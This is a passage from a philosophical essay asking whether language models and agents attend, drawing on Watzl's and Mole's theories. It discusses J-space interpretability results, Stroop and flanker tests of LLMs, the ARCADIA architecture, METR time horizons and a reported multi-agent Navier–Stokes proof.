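The most relevant objection for Watzl's account comes from Butlin and colleagues, in the same collection. They agree that some of a model's representations have a special status, because the model can report them and reason with them, but these could be a mere set rather than a unified stream. The contents of a stream compete for entry, and what is already there influences what comes next. In a mere set, some representations might be available for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence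 between them. The lens could find both kinds, since it detects anything that tends to affect later words. Butlin and colleagues see signs of a stream, including the limited capacity and some attention heads that seem to specialise in passing on the J-space's contents, but they find the evidence inconclusive.

### From availability to priority

If the contents of the J-space form a stream, they could also form a single priority system. They share a format, there is limited room for them, and many of the same processes use them. If one gained influence, another could then lose it, as may have happened with the fruit and the calculation.

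The J-space also seems to change in the ways that Watzl's theory requires. When a list moved to a new category, that category quickly replaced the old one in the J-space, much as something salient captures a person's attention. Instructions and questions also changed what was in the J-space. When the researchers asked a model what came next in a story about past events, it correctly used the past tense, but "past" wasn't in its J-space as it read the story. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared, although the story was the same. Perhaps the model gave higher priority to something it already represented.

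But Gurnee and colleagues say that the J-space puts information from elsewhere in the model into words. If so, the model may have formed a new thought, that the events are in the past, rather than raising the priority of an existing one. Watzl would count this as a change of priority alone only if the thought already existed.

Information can be available to many processes without having priority. Everyone in an office can read all the notices on a board, but this doesn't tell them which to deal with first. The lens ranks words by how strongly a model's activity disposes it to say them, which can differ from how much they guide what it does. "Spanish" was in the J-space about as often when the model was continuing the passage as when it was naming the language, but it affected only the naming. The character count guided the line breaks without appearing in the J-space. The words also don't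 each stand for a separate mental state, since dozens of animal names may together represent the single idea of animals.

A better test would be to strengthen one item in the J-space without changing its content. If the J-space contains a priority structure, that item should gain influence over many different tasks, and other items should lose some. The model should also be able to make such changes itself when circumstances call for them. Suppose your letter contains a name spelled in two ways and a date that looks wrong. If you mention that a court will read the letter tomorrow, the date may become more important. To find evidence of priority, researchers would have to show that mentioning the court gave the model's representation of the date more influence over the reply without changing what the model represented about the date or the name.

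Gurnee and colleagues haven't worked out what causes information to enter the J-space. Until someone does, we can't say whether the model's own states regulate the J-space's contents, as Watzl requires, or whether fixed routines regulate them in response to the prompt.

On Watzl's account, a model writing a reply attends if the contents of its J-space are mental states of the whole model, their relative strength determines which of them guide the reply, and the model's own states regulate that strength. Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence for representations gives some support to the first condition, although people who think mental states must be connected to consciousness will want more evidence. The second condition matters most, and the experiments haven't established it, because they show what happens when researchers replace or remove something in the J-space but don't show how its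 contents rank against one another. If Butlin and colleagues' more cautious reading is correct, the model may have several separate priority systems, or none.

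## Language models taking the Stroop test

Psychologists often study attention by giving people something to ignore and counting their mistakes. Researchers have tried this on language models, and some conclude from the mistakes that models lack an important part of human attention. The usual test is the Stroop task, which the American psychologist John Ridley Stroop introduced in 1935.

In the Stroop test, a person sees colour names printed in coloured ink and has to name the ink colour while ignoring the word. If RED appears in blue ink, the item is conflicting and the right answer is "blue". In a matching item the word and the ink agree, and a neutral item has a word unrelated to colour or a row of Xs. Adults read so automatically that conflicting items slow them down, though they still get most of them right.

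*Electrophysiological Explorations of the Bilingual Advantage* explains the usual Stroop measures. Suppose someone takes 650 milliseconds on matching items, 700 on neutral ones and 800 on conflicting ones. Their Stroop effect is 150 milliseconds (conflicting minus matching), made up of 100 milliseconds of interference (conflicting minus neutral) and 50 of facilitation (neutral minus matching).

Psychologists often take a small Stroop effect as a sign of good executive control, which here means keeping to an instruction against a stronger habit, but this is disputable even in people. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* reports an experiment in which people only looked at words and coloured objects. The difference in timing between their brain responses to words and to colours correlated with their interference in the Stroop task. Someone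 could therefore have a large Stroop effect because of how quickly they process words, rather than because of weak control. *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* adds that reaction times and error rates are poor guides to what causes the interference, because it can arise at many points between starting the task and giving an answer.

### Forty words in one image

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, reported that leading language models failed the Stroop task as the word lists got longer. PNAS Nexus published the full study in June 2026. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model received an image of one to forty words and had to either read the words or name their colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, described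 five kinds of list: colour words shown in the matching colour, colour words shown in a conflicting colour, a mixture of the two, neutral office-related words, and strings of Xs.

TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports these GPT-4o scores for naming the colours in lists where the words and colours conflict. The last column multiplies accuracy by list length.

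| Words in the list | Accuracy | Colours right per list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed accurate for longer, scoring 76% at 20 words, but fell to 24% at 40. People stay at about 95% even in tests that last up to an hour.

Both models read the words almost perfectly and named colours very well in matching lists, although heise's *Stroop effect* reports some decline at 40 words. They made almost no mistakes with strings of Xs at any list length. Mixed lists were the hardest, and accuracy on their conflicting items dropped to nearly zero, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. Dolan reports 1% accuracy for GPT-4o on conflicting lists of 20 and 40 words, but those figures probably belong to the mixed lists too.

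GPT-4o got roughly five colours right per list, whatever the length. It might have named the first few colours and then begun reading the words. If it had instead started guessing among the five possible colours, it would have got about 12 out of 40 right (the first five plus a fifth of the other 35). But averages can't show whether it did this, and Claude doesn't fit the pattern. Claude got about 15 right in lists of 20 and only about 10 in lists of 40, so the extra words must have made it worse at naming the first 20 colours, at least in some lists.

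In one conversation in January 2025, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten colour words printed in conflicting colours, with no instructions. The model identified the Stroop test and tried to match each word with its colour, but got three of the ten wrong. The researchers conclude that recognising the task isn't enough for carrying it out. The conversation is a good illustration of this, though it involved only one list and nobody had told the model to name the colours.

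In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found only slight improvements, except that GPT-5 made no mistakes when it wrote and ran a program to identify the colours. All five models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced, and no one seems to have published a rerun on the newer ones.

Patel thinks this happens because transformers have no explicit mechanism by which a goal can suppress a strong habit. He says an instruction can only make reading less likely. The paper goes further and calls the limitation "inherent to the architectural constraints of transformer-based LLMs". In his interview with Dolan, Patel is more cautious, saying "We are not claiming that LLMs cannot do this task". He expects that models could handle longer lists after more training, but by learning this particular task rather than a general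 form of control.

### Other models, other conflicts

GPT-4o scored 15% on a list of forty words, but it did much better in a different Stroop experiment that showed it one word at a time. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Psychophysics*, tested 108 vision-language models, which take both images and text, on 2,220 trials. Besides the Stroop task they used flanker tasks, in which you have to identify the letter or number in the middle of a row and ignore its neighbours. The models chose between two answers each time. As a group they did worse on conflicting items, but some scored near chance and others were almost perfect. GPT-4o could resolve the standard conflicts and struggled only with a harder version in which the possible answers were also coloured words.

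Luo and colleagues conclude that a limited form of human-like executive function may have emerged in these models. They base this on a resemblance between the models' errors and those people make under time pressure, but two quite different causes might produce that resemblance. Still, their results count against the idea that transformers can't resolve this kind of conflict at all.

Models also have trouble with the Stroop test when it contains no image. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open-weight models a plain-text version, with a written label in place of the ink. The models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on conflicting ones. People's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5% in an earlier study of the ordinary task. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

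Conflict affected the larger models less. In the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, it raised the error rate by only about four percentage points more than it did in people, and the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no difference. The comparison is rough because nobody gave the text version to people. It's also unclear whether the weaker models understood the task, since a model that just reads every word will get all the matching items right.

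The wording of the instruction can matter even more. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed models one word at a time. When they asked Qwen2-VL-7B for the ink colour of the text, it answered correctly for about 60% of conflicting words. When they told it to ignore the written word and answer only with the ink colour, its accuracy fell to about 31%. Across nine other wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. The researchers suggest that mentioning the word may draw the model towards it, which would resemble the trouble Claude models had when told not to think about something. A model's score on the Stroop task is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the instruction was worded.

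Written reasoning can remove most of the difficulty of a simpler task. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a text version of the letter flanker task, in which people typically score 93–96% on conflicting items.

| Model | Matching items | Conflicting items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.4% | 47.1% |
| The same model, trained to reason | 97.7% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 91.7% | 63.8% |
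| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 99.4% | 98.5% |

The reasoning models are transformers too, so the architecture doesn't make failure inevitable whenever a distraction competes with an instruction. Patel objects that a model that writes out its reasoning is avoiding the conflict, like a person who blurs their vision so as not to read the words. The objection is fair if the test is meant to measure how well someone suppresses a habit. But a person who blurs their vision is still attending to the colours, and may be trying harder than anyone else taking the test. The reasoning was very inefficient, however. Models could write thousands of tokens about which letter was in the middle, and they wrote just as much when all the letters called for the same answer.

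Reasoning helped less with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task. The test-taker has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by number, colour or shape, and the rule changes without warning every 10 to 15 cards. Healthy adults get about 77% right. Six models without reasoning got between 12% and 32% with instructions like the ones people receive, and the best reached 52% when given advice on strategy. Of the reasoning models, Qwen3-8B reached 53% and the Llama model never got above 30%.

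The card-sorting failures are of a different kind. People who go wrong at card sorting often stick to the old rule after it has changed. The models seldom did that, because they had hardly learned the old rule. Card sorting therefore gives little support to Patel's explanation, in which a strong habit overrides an instruction that the model has understood.

### What else could cause the errors

Patel and colleagues' controls make it unlikely that trouble making out small letters, or losing track of which word comes next, is enough by itself to explain why a model fails on a long list. The models could name the colours of forty strings of Xs, each as long as the colour word it replaced, and could read forty words in order.

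But strings of Xs don't test everything that differs between a neutral list and a conflicting one. Before a language model can use an image, another network has to turn it into numbers, and that step may preserve the colour of a word less well than the colour of a string of Xs. Teker and colleagues found something like this in CLIP, a network that measures how well a caption fits an image. CLIP picked the right ink for about 20% of conflicting words but about 78% of scrambled, meaningless ones. Adding a word to a coloured image also changed CLIP's representation of it more than adding a colour to a word did.

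CLIP's scores show the same contrast between words and meaningless strings that seemed to reveal a lapse of control in GPT-4o, even though CLIP doesn't follow instructions and so can't forget them. Whatever causes the contrast in CLIP can't fully explain GPT-4o's results, because GPT-4o named colours well in short lists, but a crowded image might leave it with less information about the colour of each word. Hou and colleagues' text version of the test avoids this problem because it uses no images, and the smaller models still answered with the word. However, Hou and colleagues tested different models from Patel.

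Conflict might also make the model more likely to lose its place. Suppose a list begins with RED in blue ink, and the word BLUE appears further down. After correctly writing "blue", the model has to find its place in the list before moving to the next item, but its last answer matches a word in the wrong part of the list. In a matching list the answer and the word would agree, and in a list of Xs there would be no word to confuse it with. This is only a possibility, but it predicts good scores on the control lists and bad ones on the conflicting lists, as a failure of executive control does.

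Researchers could separate these explanations by recording every wrong answer together with its position, and not just the percentage correct.

| What went wrong | Typical wrong answers | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Reading intrudes now and then | The word at that position, scattered through the list | Making the word harder to read |
| The model has switched to reading | The word at every position after a certain point | Repeating the instruction halfway through |
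| The model has lost its place | The ink of a nearby item | Numbering the items, or asking about just one |
| The image step has lost the colour | The word, or a guess | Enlarging the image, or writing the colour as text |

The nearly zero scores in mixed lists count against the idea that the models lost their place, since a model naming the wrong item's ink would sometimes be right by luck. The scores fit Dolan's statement that the models went back to reading. However, in their earlier *Supplementary Materials* (2025), Patel, Wang and Fan wrote that accuracy fell "toward chance levels", which would suggest guessing. Guessing and reading the word are different failures, even if both appear as a sharp drop in accuracy on a graph.

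When a language model says the word instead of the ink colour, researchers can't tell from the answer alone whether the word outcompeted the colour or the colour never reached the model. To find out, they would have to look inside the model as it answers. If they could detect the ink colour there, and the model answered correctly once they weakened its representation of the word, then the word had been competing with the colour. If they found no trace of the colour, then it never reached the model, as if a person were taking the test in black and white.

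### Distracted, or doing something else?

If the errors do come from reading, we can again draw inferences from Mole's and Watzl's conditions. For Mole, a model attends to naming the colours only if nothing it could use for the task is being used for anything else. The task requires it to choose the name of a colour. If RED in blue ink makes it choose "red", reading has taken over a capacity the task needs, and reading doesn't serve the task. Such an error is evidence that the model had lost unison, provided that naming the colours was a task for it.

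The same reasoning applies to people who answer correctly. When someone says "blue" a tenth of a second late, the printed word has probably interfered with their choice of a colour name. On Mole's condition, they briefly fell short of unison, as has nearly everyone who has taken the test. Mole can call this partial attention, as he can with the proofreader, but counting errors will still miss some lapses. De Langis and colleagues found a possible counterpart in models, which gave the correct letter a lower probability on conflicting flanker items even when they chose it.

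The model might also have switched tasks. Someone asked to name colours might absent-mindedly start reading the words aloud instead, and do so with complete concentration. Their answers would be wrong only by the standard of the task they were given. Similarly, if GPT-4o named five colours and then read the remaining 35 words, it might have been in unison throughout. Scattered errors would be better evidence of lost unison than a clean switch from naming to reading.

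Claude's performance on the unlabelled list shows why recognising a task doesn't settle which task a model is performing. A model could describe the Stroop test accurately because it has read many descriptions of it, yet not use that knowledge to produce its answers. Mole requires understanding to guide the performance. Claude got seven out of ten right, which suggests some guidance, since reading the words alone would have got none right, but a model that matched words with inks by a fixed routine might score the same. CLIP is an easier case because it has no task, so on Mole's account its bias towards words isn't distraction.

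### When the word has priority

Watzl can describe the same error as attention going to the wrong thing, rather than as a loss of attention. Let I be the model's state of registering blue ink, and W its state of reading RED. The instruction should give I priority over W. If the model says "red", then perhaps W had priority over I (W ≻ I), because the word was salient and executive control failed to suppress it. The word would then have captured the model's attention, as a beeping phone does in a cinema. Falling accuracy in longer lists would mean that the instruction was losing its influence over the priority ordering, not that attention was decreasing.

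Patel uses similar language to describe what he thinks transformers lack, which is a goal that "enforces priority among competing representations". Even if he is right about executive control, the models could still have attention on Watzl's account. People with poor control also have priorities, though not always the ones they would like. Mole doesn't need a separate mechanism for control either, since he thinks attention isn't a mechanism.

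However, a word can determine an answer without capturing anyone's attention. If the word always determined the answer, the model would be more like Watzl's earthworm than his bumblebee. The experiments do show some flexibility, since GPT-4o named colours in short lists and Qwen2-VL's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. But Teker and colleagues' basic question, "What color is the word in this image?", can refer to either the ink colour or the colour that the word names. Rewording it may therefore change how the model interprets the question, and Watzl wouldn't count that as a change of priority alone.

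Teker and colleagues also altered CLIP's representations directly. Changes related to the word reliably shifted its preferences, while changes related to the colour had much less effect. This is evidence that one feature has more influence than another, which is part of what priority involves. But nothing in the experiment suggests that CLIP regulates that influence, or that its features are mental states. GPT-4o and Claude might have mental states, but Patel and colleagues measured only their answers.

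### What a perfect score would show

A newer model may well name forty colours without a mistake, if one hasn't already, but that wouldn't prove that it attends. A light meter could do it too, and would show no interference because it can't read. Luo and colleagues point out that a model biased towards colour could pass the ordinary Stroop task in much the same way, which is one reason they added harder versions.

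A better test would make both the word and the ink matter. Researchers could ask a model to name the ink of words in capitals and read the words in lower case, then reverse the rule partway through the same list, and finally ask which words had appeared in blue. A model that passed would have some of the understanding that Mole requires for a task, and would have kept the words it was ignoring available, as Watzl's low-priority states should be. But it could still have used spare capacity for something irrelevant, which Mole's condition forbids, and it might have followed a fixed routine for each rule without ordering any mental states. A short program could pass the same test, so researchers would still need to find out how the model did it.

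## Agents that keep to a goal for hours, alone or in teams

A Stroop test takes minutes, and the tester chooses the only distraction. Someone doing a long job has to get back to it after every phone call, remember what they have already tried, and notice when a side issue has displaced the main task. Language models now do long jobs too, as agents running in a loop with tools and stored notes. This section starts with an older and much simpler program whose designers made attention central.

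### ARCADIA's cycle

Paul Bello and Will Bridewell designed ARCADIA at the US Naval Research Laboratory to model human perception and thought. It consists of many small programs, called components, that work in parallel. One might pick out shapes in a video while another stores objects in a short-term memory. The components share their results through a common store called accessible content. Bridewell and Bello (2015), in *Incremental Object Perception in an Attention-Driven Cognitive Architecture*, describe a cycle that works like this:

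1. Every component receives the contents of the store, including the one item that is currently in focus. Some components also receive new images from a camera.
2. Each component that finds something it can work on does so, and puts its results in the store.
3. A priority list picks one item from the store as the new focus.
4. ARCADIA broadcasts that item to all the components, and the cycle starts again.

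A cycle stands for 25 milliseconds, so the focus can change 40 times a second. ARCADIA processes an item differently when it is in focus. For example, it registers colours and shapes all over an image but binds them into an object only at the place in focus, as in Treisman's theory. When ARCADIA's task is to spot changes, its list puts changed objects first, then new objects, then places worth looking at. ARCADIA breaks ties arbitrarily.

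The list can also protect an action from interruption. O'Neill, Bridewell and Bello (2018), in *Time-Based Resource Sharing in ARCADIA*, gave the program a test in which it had to remember letters while reading digits aloud. Finishing a digit it had started to say came first on the list, and refreshing its memory of the letters came last. On each cycle, a letter's activation, A, became

- A + r(1 − A) if the letter was in focus, or
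- A − dA if it wasn't.

In one version, the decay rate d averaged 0.025. At that rate, a fully active letter that got no attention would fall to 36% in a second, and after about 2.3 seconds it would be below the 10% ARCADIA needed to recall it. Like people, ARCADIA remembered fewer letters when it had to read more digits per second.

A system can have a single focus without being in cognitive unison, because its other components keep working while one item is in focus, and what they do may not serve the task. Mole would also ask whether ARCADIA's own understanding guides what it does, since the researchers wrote its priority lists for particular tasks.

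### Two foci at once

In the discussion below *Structures of the Mind*, Bello argued to Watzl that a system like this can have only one focus at a time. If ARCADIA broadcast two items together, every component that received them would have to select which to process first. The components would then be setting the priorities that attention was supposed to set for them. The system would also have to combine their results afterwards. Watzl replied that two states can share top priority in a single system, as he thinks happens when people track several moving objects. Bello answered that he and his colleagues had a way to explain such tracking without a second focus.

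Bello's argument holds for a system that works by broadcasting, but Watzl doesn't define priority in terms of broadcasting. In ARCADIA, two items can tie for the top of the priority list, although only one then becomes the focus. So Watzl could say that two items are at the top of the ordering, and Bello that there is only one focus, without contradicting each other.

Another of Bello's claims matters more for an agent's work than this disagreement. *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (Bello and Bridewell, 2017) argues that the kind of agency people have depends on controlling attention. A thermostat follows fixed rules. A thirsty deer that smells a bear is more flexible, because whether it drinks or runs depends on what draws its attention. A person can also commit to a goal and protect that commitment. Bello and Bridewell imagine someone who has decided to eat healthily but stops at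 a café that sells doughnuts. She notices she is hungry and buys one, because nothing else there will satisfy her hunger. If she had known how she would react, she could have gone somewhere else.

A language-model agent could protect a goal in similar ways, by muting notifications or writing the goal at the top of its notes. But if the engineers who built its loop did these things for it, they would be the ones protecting the goal.

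### How long the tasks are

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its online shop sometimes charges customers twice. The agent keeps notes on what it has tried, along with a to-do list: reproduce the fault, find the cause, fix it, run the tests, refund the customers. While it works, it receives an alert that the disk is nearly full, and a manager asks for a chart of last month's sales.

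Agents can now do software jobs that would take a person hours or much longer. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

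These hours are the time a skilled person would need for the task, not the time an agent spent on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people it times have about five years' experience on average but, like new employees, don't know the project. The exact horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed them and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whichever method of calculation was used. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the differences between individuals, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If that applied to the 27 hours, the true figure could be from about 12 to 62 hours.

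The larger problem for studying attention is that METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified, to be fair to both people and machines, so they probably contain few interruptions. An agent could do very well on them and still stop working on the double charges as soon as someone asked for a sales chart.

### Notes, tools and spare copies

Mole's account applies to the agent only if fixing the fault counts as a task for it. If it does, we have to decide what belongs in the agent's background set.

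The set of cognitive resources in Mole's condition plausibly includes the agent's ability to use its notes. The proofreader relied on memory to know how a name was spelled on an earlier page, and the agent gets the same sort of help by opening a file. A file involves no thinking while it sits on a disk, but the same is true of a memory that nobody is recalling, so the ability to use notes can still count as a cognitive resource. If the agent starts filling its notes with ideas for the sales chart, it is using a resource it needs for the repair on a different task, and it has lost unison.

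Whether tools belong in the set depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is just the model, running pass after pass, then a program that searches old orders is an instrument it uses, like a proofreader's dictionary. If the agent is the whole loop, the program is more like one of its own abilities. The two views disagree if the agent starts a search through a million orders, finds the fault somewhere else and accidentally leaves the search running. The first view gives the more sensible answer in this case, that the agent is still in unison, since nobody would call a proofreader distracted because she had left the printer running. On the second view the agent has lost unison, because one of its resources is busy with something that no longer serves the task.

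Many agents can also start copies of themselves to do parts of a job. An agent that could start a thousand copies but starts none is no less attentive, because copies that haven't been started aren't busy with anything, and idle resources don't break unison.

Copies that are already running are more of a problem, because the same model may be answering thousands of other people's questions while the agent works on the double charges. If all those copies were in the background set, the agent's attention would depend on what strangers were asking them. Mole's definition avoids this because the set includes only what the agent *can* bring to bear, and the agent can't redirect a copy that is working for someone else.

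The agent can redirect the copies it started, so if one of them starts making the sales chart, Mole's condition seems to imply that the agent is no longer fully attending to the fault. But a copy that works from its own context and sends back a summary at the end is more like a colleague than a part of the agent's mind, and a detective can be absorbed in a case while her assistant daydreams. So it makes more sense to treat the copies as a team than to add them all to one agent's background set.

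### Is persistence a sign of attention?

In *What is Attention?*, Mole and Henry say that paying attention helps to explain how effective, persistent, fast and accurate someone is. If so, these qualities are evidence of attention in people. In a machine, the strength of this evidence depends on what else could explain the qualities.

Speed is very weak evidence, because a company can make an agent faster by running it on better chips.

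Persistence is also weak evidence of attention, since even a thermostat can keep a house at 19 degrees for years. A person who is still working on the same fault after ten hours has probably resisted boredom, tiredness and their phone. An agent may have had nothing to resist, because an ordinary program runs the model repeatedly until the job is finished or the money runs out, and it can put the goal back into the context each time.

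Even in people, long stretches of organised behaviour don't always show that a person's understanding is guiding what they do. Bello and Bridewell discuss Kenneth Parks, a Canadian who, while sleepwalking, drove to his in-laws' house, found a knife and attacked them. The courts acquitted him because his actions were unconscious and involuntary.

Accuracy is better evidence, since small lapses add up over a long job. Suppose a job has 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, an agent has to get about 99.93% of the steps right, because 0.9993 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.5. If it catches and repairs half its mistakes, it can make twice as many and still succeed about half the time. An agent whose thoughts kept straying would struggle to meet either standard. But agents can also become more accurate by learning more about databases, so a longer time horizon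 doesn't by itself mean they have become more attentive.

We could learn more by varying the distractions while keeping the job the same. An attentive agent should put off the sales chart and pick up the repair where it left off, but it should deal with the disk promptly, because a full disk could ruin the repair. An agent that ignored every message would also keep working on the repair, but only until the disk filled up. We could also stop the loop from repeating the goal and see whether the agent looked it up in its notes when it lost track. If it did, the agent would be partly keeping itself to the goal, which the loop usually does for it.

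### Why a to-do list isn't a priority structure

In *Structures of the Mind*, Watzl instead says that you play football attentively if the experiences, goals and intentions involved in playing have priority. On this view, the agent would be working attentively on the double charges only if the states involved in fixing them had priority over its other current states, such as its awareness that the manager wants a chart.

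The to-do list doesn't show whether they do, because it orders tasks, and that order can differ from the order of someone's mental states. A person can write "tax return" at the top of a list and then spend the morning planning a holiday. Putting the list into the model's context doesn't settle the question either. The model may then represent that the tests come fourth, but that is a single state that represents an order, whereas Watzl's theory requires the states themselves to be ordered.

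ARCADIA's priority list is closer to what Watzl describes, although it is also just a list. It ranks items currently in the system, and the top item influences all the components. But the researchers decided what should come first when they wrote the list. For an agent's ordering to be its own, it would have to meet three conditions, each of which we can test.

The ordering should respond to events. When the alert about the disk arrives, the disk should become more important to the agent even if nobody edits the list. But the response shouldn't follow a fixed routine. If the newest message always takes top priority, the agent is no more flexible than Watzl's earthworm. The same alert should have less effect if the agent is in the middle of a refund that it can't safely interrupt.

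The ordering should also reflect the agent's goals. If someone secretly moves "refund the customers" above "find the cause" on the agent's to-do list, and the agent simply follows the list, it will send out refunds before it knows who was overcharged. If the agent instead notices that the order makes no sense and corrects it, the list was only a record of priorities the agent keeps elsewhere. The correction wouldn't show that those priorities are an ordering of mental states, because the agent might have worked out the right order from its beliefs about refunds.

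So the ordering should be able to change what the agent does next without changing its beliefs. This is the hardest of the three to test, because almost any message gives an agent new information. If the manager mentions the refunds again, the agent may conclude that they matter more than it had thought. An experimenter could avoid this by having a clock name a random item from the list every few minutes and telling the agent that the choice means nothing. Carrasco and her colleagues took the same precaution with their black dot. If the agent turns to the refunds sooner after the clock names them, but still gives the same answers about the fault, the deadline and the disk, the reminder has probably changed a priority and not a belief.

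A well-run agent might ignore the clock, as a person might ignore a colleague's radio. This wouldn't show that the agent lacked priorities, since executive control may have overruled the reminder. Researchers would have to make the reminders harder to ignore, or look inside the model for signs that the refunds had briefly gained influence.

### Ten thousand agents and one problem

In September 2026, a large team of agents kept to one goal long enough to solve the famous problem of whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, or "blow up". Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 autonomous agents, directed by mathematicians at OpenAI, proved that solutions can blow up. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that the agents worked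 on the problem for 88 hours, then spent 17 hours putting the proof into a form that a computer could check. If they all ran for the whole 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would have taken a single agent about a century.

The proof shows that enough of the agents stayed on the problem, but some of them may have drifted without anyone noticing. Failed attempts don't count as drifting. A Chinese account, 雷峰网's *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题？*, describes the work as a loop of constructing, correcting and verifying. In such a loop, a failed construction can still serve the task by showing what to correct.

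Mole's condition is very demanding for a team of 10,000 agents. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of being off task at any moment, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are on task is about 37%. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of being off task, they are all on task at only about one moment in 22,000. A large team would therefore almost never give a problem its full attention, even if its members were far more reliable than any person. Mole can call this partial attention, but that is an odd description of a team that solved the problem in under four days.

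OpenAI's mathematicians presumably slept at some point during the 88 hours. If anyone was attending to the proof then, it was the agents, individually or as a group. The mathematicians had the task and understood it, so we might treat the agents as resources they were using. But even if everything they had set to work was serving the proof while they slept, nobody would say that the mathematicians were attending to it.

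Each agent could attend to its own part without the group attending to anything. If every agent proves one small result without knowing what it is for, and an ordinary program puts the results together, each agent may be in cognitive unison, but no understanding guides the whole. On Mole's account, the group then has no task to attend to. The players in an orchestra, by contrast, hear one another and adjust, even though none of them plays the whole symphony, and if the conductor skips a repeat they can all skip it together.

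A team of agents could be like an orchestra in this respect. The mathematicians could test this by changing the problem halfway through, for instance by asking for a solution with a different kind of starting flow. If the agents dropped the results they no longer needed and divided the new work sensibly, the group would show some of the capacity to deal with alternatives that Mole calls understanding, even if no single agent understood the whole proof. The task would have to belong to the group itself, because in Mole's theory there can be unison only in a task that belongs to a subject.

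### What a team puts first

Groups can have priorities too. In *Virtuous Collective Attention*, Isabel Kaeslin points out that a group of scientists puts some topics in the foreground and leaves others in the background. Kaeslin develops the philosopher Miranda Fricker's account of group virtue and asks how a group can reliably attend well even though its members come and go.

She answers, first, that a group consists of roles, which she calls practical identities, rather than individuals. The same person can have several roles with conflicting values. A cyclist who is also a regular at a café on a bike route may want people to keep off the route when she is riding, but want cyclists to slow down when she is carrying her coffee across it. A university department can stay committed to thorough research even as all its professors and students are replaced, as long as the new people take on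 the same roles. Second, she says that a group makes its commitments stable by turning them into rules and procedures. These keep the group acting on its commitments even when some members aren't motivated, as good habits do for a person.

This suits teams of agents well. One model can fill every role, with some copies trying to prove a result and others looking for mistakes in it. A rule that nobody may use a result until a checker has passed it would keep the team careful even if many of the provers rushed. An occasional stray agent also matters less on Kaeslin's account than on Mole's, since the team's commitment doesn't depend on any one member.

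But like the to-do list, rules can settle what a team does first without ordering anyone's mental states. Kaeslin argues that a group needs such rules to attend virtuously, but she doesn't say that they are enough for attention. On Watzl's account, the team would also need beliefs and goals of its own, arranged in a single ordering. Ten thousand agents that each had a priority structure would have 10,000 separate orderings. To form a single one, what happens to one agent would have to affect the priorities of the rest. For example, if a checker found a gap in a result that half the proof relied on, closing the gap should become urgent throughout the team, and agents working on less important results should be ready to leave them.

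ARCADIA would handle this by broadcasting the gap to every agent. A team that always did so would waste most of its members, because the point of having 10,000 agents is to work on many things at once. But Bello's objection to having more than one focus then applies, because something has to fit all the results together. In mathematics, the agents can leave much of that work to a proof checker. If one agent states a result precisely and another proves it, the checker can confirm that the proof matches the statement without attending to anything.
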